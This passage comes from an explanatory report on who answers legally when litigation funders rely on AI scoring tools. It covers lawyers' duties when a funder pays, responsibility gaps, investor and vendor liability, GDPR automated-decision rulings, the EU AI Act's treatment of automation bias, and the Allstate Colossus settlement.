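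Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. Vos wrote in the foreword to the taskforce's statement that few cases about liability for AI had reached the courts.

### When a funder pays the lawyer

A falling score can set the manufacturer against its funder. Suppose the funding contract gives the funder the first $1 million of any recovery, and the customer offers $1.2 million to settle the $4 million claim. Going to trial would cost the funder another $500,000. These are the average results from this point on:

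| | Accept $1.2 million | Trial, 70% chance | Trial, 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | $1 million | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
| Manufacturer | $200,000 | $2.1 million | $1.35 million |

The funder prefers the settlement at either score. Without an offer, it would keep paying at 70% but would rather stop at 45%. The manufacturer does better on average by going to trial in both situations, provided someone pays for it.

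Rule 5.4(c) of the Massachusetts *Rules of Professional Conduct* forbids lawyers to let a person who pays them direct or regulate their professional judgment. The ABA's comment on the rule, in *Law Firms And Associations*, adds that being paid by someone else doesn't change the lawyer's obligation to the client. Under Model Rule 1.8(f), the client must give informed consent to the third-party payment, and the lawyer must keep the client's information confidential. The manufacturer's lawyer can pass on the funder's view and the new score, but must base any settlement advice on what is best for the manufacturer.

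The insurer in the fire district case had hired and paid Matson and had decided to make no offer, but the court held that his only client was the fire district. The court therefore dismissed the insurer's own negligence claim against him. A funder's legal position differs from an insurer's, but a funder also shouldn't assume that a lawyer it pays owes it the duties owed to a client.

These professional rules bind only the lawyer, so they don't prevent a funder from pressing the manufacturer directly. The funding contract largely determines what the funder can do. In England and Wales, members of the Association of Litigation Funders follow a voluntary code that forbids them from trying to make the client's lawyers hand over control of the case. A contract can let the funder stop paying if it is reasonably no longer satisfied with the merits, or reasonably believes that the case is no longer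 commercially viable. If the funder and client disagree about settling or ending the funding, a senior barrister gives a binding opinion.

A lower score isn't always a good reason to lose faith in a case. If the score fell from 70% to 45% because the judge excluded the delivery records, the case really is weaker. But a score can also fall because the vendor released a new version of the tool. Nothing about the case has changed then, and the funder should find out why the two versions give different scores before it stops paying. The manufacturer's lawyer should ask what caused the drop, and should try to negotiate a contract that doesn't let the funder withdraw because of a score alone.

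If the funder does stop paying, the lawyer's own interests can also conflict with the client's. A settlement would pay the outstanding fees, while a trial might mean months of unpaid work. The lawyer has to tell the manufacturer about that conflict and may need its written consent to continue. A lawyer can sometimes withdraw when a client can't pay, but usually needs the court's permission once a lawsuit is under way. The manufacturer would then have to find another funder, which may see the first one's decision to stop paying as a sign that the claim is weak.

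## Who answers for a funding decision driven by a model

A lawyer who mishandles a forecast may have to answer to a regulator and the client. A litigation funder often has no professional regulator, and the claimants it turns away aren't its clients. Whether anyone answers for a funder's decision depends mostly on contracts, investor protection law and, for individuals in the European Union, data protection law.

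To "answer" for a result can mean having caused it, owing someone an explanation of it, or being liable, meaning the law can make you pay. Each of these can apply to a different person. A programmer whose mistake inflated a score helped cause the loss but may owe the fund's investors neither an explanation nor money. The fund's manager may owe them an explanation even if nobody was careless.

### From the vendor to the claimant

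Suppose a vendor trains a tool only on cases that ended in a judgment, and the tool gives one claim a 40% chance of winning when the true chance is 20%. An analyst at the funder copies the 40% into a memo. The investment committee reads only the memo and commits $2 million of the fund's money to the claim, which then fails.

The same week, a dismissed sales manager seeks funding to sue for unpaid commission, because she can't afford to sue without it. The tool puts her chance of winning at 25%, when her true chance is 60%. The committee has told analysts to reject anything below 30%, so the analyst rejects her claim within a minute.

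| | Part in the two results | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Chose the training cases and sold the tool for this use | How it built and tested the model |
| Analyst | Passed on the 40% and rejected the 25% | What they read, and why they agreed with the tool |
| Committee | Approved the $2 million and set the 30% rule | Why it trusted the tool, and how much |

The fund's investors and the sales manager bear the results. They would need to hear from all three of the other parties to get a full explanation, because the vendor doesn't know how the funder used the score and the committee doesn't know how the tool produced it.

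Both errors changed the funder's decision. On the earlier example's terms, which break even at 29%, the funder would have declined the first claim at 20% and backed the sales manager's at 60%.

### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behavior.
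2. A learning machine follows patterns that its makers didn't write and can't fully predict.
3. Its makers and users therefore lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so nobody is responsible.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Many prediction tools stay fixed between versions, so a funder can test one before relying on it. The vendor could have predicted that a tool trained only on judgments would misjudge some claims that normally settle, and the committee could have predicted that rejecting claims automatically would turn away some good ones, even though nobody could have predicted that this sales manager would get 25%.

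People can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in a related reply in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design these systems and assign responsibility for them. This reply is convincing for funders, who can always decline to use a tool. It's weaker if a funder's committee tested the tool, had someone read a sample of the rejected claims, and still rejected a good one. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as when a careful person makes a mistake. The funder could still owe an explanation, and a law could require someone to pay without proof of fault.

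The person blamed for a decision may be the wrong one, so finding someone to blame isn't enough. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish studied, the human operator closest to an automated system took the blame despite having little control over the system, and this protected the system and its makers.

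The analyst risks taking the blame for a decision they had limited control over. Their name is on the rejection, but the committee set the 30% rule and decided how many applications an analyst had to clear in a day. An analyst with enough time, the documents and the authority to override the tool would deserve more of the blame.

### When investors lose money

A fund manager generally has to act with care and loyalty, under the law, the fund's contract or both. Buying a score from a vendor doesn't remove that duty. But a loss alone doesn't prove a breach, because careful managers also lose money. Fund contracts often also protect managers from claims over ordinary mistakes, leaving them liable for gross negligence or dishonesty. Investors who prove that the 40% was wrong would therefore still need evidence that the manager was at fault, for example by never examining the tool or by ignoring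 signs that it was failing.

Concealment can be easier to prove than carelessness. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager that used computer models to pick shares. The SEC said that the firm had found a serious error in its code and hidden it from clients. The firm agreed to pay clients $217 million for their losses and to pay a $25 million penalty. A funder that discovers its tool has been overrating claims is in a similar position. Any general warning it gave investors that the model could be inaccurate is a much weaker defense once it knows that the model is inaccurate.

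Managers can also get into trouble by exaggerating what their technology does, which critics call "AI washing". Lawsuits over companies' statements about AI are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions by US investors in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. The 15 cases from 2026 made up 13% of the main category of filings but 73% of the fall in market value across all filings. The firm measures that fall around the time the alleged truth came out, and it is usually far more than investors recover.

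Few of these suits resemble a complaint about a funder's model. Most concern companies that develop AI or build its infrastructure, and only two of the 15 fell purely into the category for companies that use AI. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) names no litigation funder.

Courts have also dismissed many of the suits. Investors have to identify a specific false statement and show that executives meant to mislead, and judges treat vague optimism as harmless. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a case against TELUS International partly because the company did have AI capabilities, even if it had exaggerated them. By that standard, a funder that promised "AI-driven selection" would be fairly safe if it used any such tool, but much more exposed if it claimed 85% accuracy on its own cases, knowing that nobody had measured it.

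These class actions protect people who bought securities, such as shares in a listed funder. Investors in a private fund would rely more on the fund's contract and on what the manager told them. They may also get less help from regulators. The Legal 500 cites a Bloomberg Law report that the SEC has stepped back from enforcement over AI washing.

### What the vendor has to pay

The funder could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the funder pays $60,000 a year for the tool and loses $2 million on the claim, that cap would limit its recovery to 3% of the loss, even if it proved the vendor had broken the contract. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and state that the customer hasn't relied on anything outside the document, such as an accuracy figure on a website.

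Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, with some exceptions. Under English law, for example, a court can strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a vendor's standard terms, and a vendor can't exclude liability for its own fraud. A buyer is better protected if the contract itself states the accuracy figure, the type of case and the definition of a win. The fund's investors and the sales manager have no contract with the vendor.

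The EU's revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a failed investment or a lawsuit that someone couldn't afford to bring, because both are purely financial losses. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But it compensates individuals only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data.

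### When a funder refuses a good claim

The sales manager's position is weaker still. A funder is normally free to choose its investments, so it can reject a strong claim for a bad reason, and the refusal alone would not normally give her a case. She might have one if the funder had already signed a contract with her, had broken a discrimination law, or had carelessly advised her that her claim was weak, knowing that she would rely on the advice.

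The claimant probably doesn't know that a tool scored her claim, so she can't point out what it got wrong. An explanation could help her even if she receives no compensation. If it showed that the tool never received her commission agreement, she could send the agreement to the funder and ask it to reconsider, or make sure that the next funder had it. In the EU, she may have a right to such an explanation.

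### Scores under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A vendor might argue that it only supplies a number, and a funder might argue that its staff make the decisions.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), rejected a similar argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its methods only broadly, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

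The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The agency could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court closed this practical version of the responsibility gap by giving the agency legal duties.

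Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The CJEU's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria dealt with what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

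Nobody appears to have applied these rulings to litigation funding, so this is an inference. The sales manager is an individual, and losing the only realistic way to bring her claim seems at least as serious as losing a phone contract. The committee's 30% rule makes the score decisive. If the tool used her personal data, she would have a good argument that Article 22 applies, and she might learn that the commission agreement would have raised her score to 55%. The GDPR also allows compensation for damage caused by a breach, but she would have to prove the damage.

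Article 22 covers automated processing in general, so a funder may gain little by arguing that its score mainly predicts what a court will do, whereas a credit score predicts the behavior of the person asking for money. The funder would have a better argument if its analysts read the files and regularly departed from the scores. If analysts approve nearly every score by default, their signatures may not take the decision outside Article 22.

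The GDPR protects individuals but not companies. The manufacturer with the $4 million contract claim couldn't use any of these rights.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and its Annex III lists many of them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The annex's entry on the administration of justice includes systems meant to help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for bodies that resolve disputes out of court.

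Sources differ on how far that entry reaches. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, discusses outcome prediction tools for both courts and law firms, and considers legal AI systems likely to be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside the entry because these users don't act on a court's behalf. The same reasoning should exclude a funder's tool. This narrower reading fits the entry's wording better, but it isn't final, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

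The same software could become high-risk if its vendor also promoted it to judges or arbitration bodies for deciding cases. Ruling out such uses in the terms of service wouldn't prevent this if the marketing encouraged them, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterward.

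For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act places this duty expressly on the provider, although the organization using the system controls other causes of the bias, such as workload. They argue that this organization should share the duty, and that providers should have to take effective measures instead of just issuing a warning. An on-screen warning wouldn't help much when an analyst has 12 minutes per application. If the Commission's draft is right, funders don't have to provide one.

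A 2019 French law forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional behavior, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Compiling the kind of judge statistics that American lawyers buy could therefore be a crime in France, though a tool can still use information such as the type of claim. The law protects judges from being ranked and singled out, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a judge treats similar cases differently.

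### Colossus and the Allstate settlement

Insurers began using software to value injury claims long before the current tools, and regulators have already had to decide who answers for it. The US insurer Allstate used a program called Colossus on about half of its car injury claims. An adjuster entered the medical details, and the program used about 10,000 rules to score the injury's severity and a curve to convert the score into a dollar range. Allstate periodically "tuned" the curve to match recent settlements. The Consumer Federation of America says the vendor promised insurers significant savings on claims in its marketing.

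PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (2010) quotes a New York official who called Colossus a "black box to regulators." Four states led an 18-month examination, which ended in a $10 million settlement. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes the full agreement, records that the examiners analyzed data on nearly two million claims and found no institutional underpayment, but did find that managers needed to supervise the program more closely. The New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement* (2010) adds that Allstate had failed to tune the program consistently across regions.

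The examiners didn't review individual claim files, so they made no finding about whether any particular person was underpaid. Romano, a former Allstate claims manager, later criticized the investigation. In the Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, he says that unusual claims were removed from the data subjectively and that the examiners never contacted him.

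The tuning method in the agreement also becomes less useful for detecting errors in the software as adjusters follow it more closely. Allstate was to aim for a payment rate near 1.00, meaning total payments should roughly equal the amounts Colossus recommended. If 100 claims are each worth $20,000, but the program recommends $15,000 and adjusters pay that amount, the payment rate is exactly 1.00 even though every claim is underpaid. A funder that checked its tool by counting how often analysts agreed with it would have the same problem.

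Under the settlement, Allstate answered for how it used Colossus. The vendor and the individual adjusters were not parties. Allstate agreed not to make staff settle solely on the program's figure or reward them for settling above or below it. It also had to tell claimants that it might use the program, and to record its reasons if it skipped a new version. The $10 million went to state regulators, mainly to train examiners. The agreement gave claimants no rights, and the standard letters described Colossus but did not give the amount it had recommended.

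It is still a useful precedent because the regulators treated the company that used the software as responsible for supervising it. They could do so because insurers need a state license and must open their records to examiners. Few funders face a regulator with comparable powers, so an investor or claimant who wants to know what happened depends largely on the records the funder chose to keep.

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

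Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, and that experts would have to examine the conditions in which people worked, including the times at which they approved each output. For a funding decision, the useful records are:

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Version of the tool, settings and any written instructions | Whether the vendor had tested that version on similar claims |
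| Documents and data the tool received, with dates | Whether it had the wrong docket or lacked a key document |
| The original score and what it counted as a win | Whether anyone changed or misread it |
| The analyst's own estimate, made before seeing the score | How much weight the score received |
| The decision, any override and the reasons | Whether a specific fact justified it |
| Who decided, when, and after how long | Whether anyone had time to review the file |

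The funder should keep its own copy of the tool's output, because a language model may give a different answer next time and the vendor may withdraw the old version. A contract can require the vendor to keep old versions available, along with their test results. The funder also needs to protect confidential documents and delete personal data it no longer has a good reason to keep. It has to keep records of refusals as well as investments, because a refused claim, unlike a failed investment, may not appear in the accounts.

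Careful records can also be used against the funder. In the sales manager's case, they would show that the file lacked the commission agreement, that the tool gave the claim a score of 25%, and that the analyst rejected it after 50 seconds without written reasons. They would also show the committee's instruction to reject every claim below 30%. An outsider could see that the tool lacked the most important document, that the analyst had no real chance to notice, and that the committee's rule had made the score decisive.
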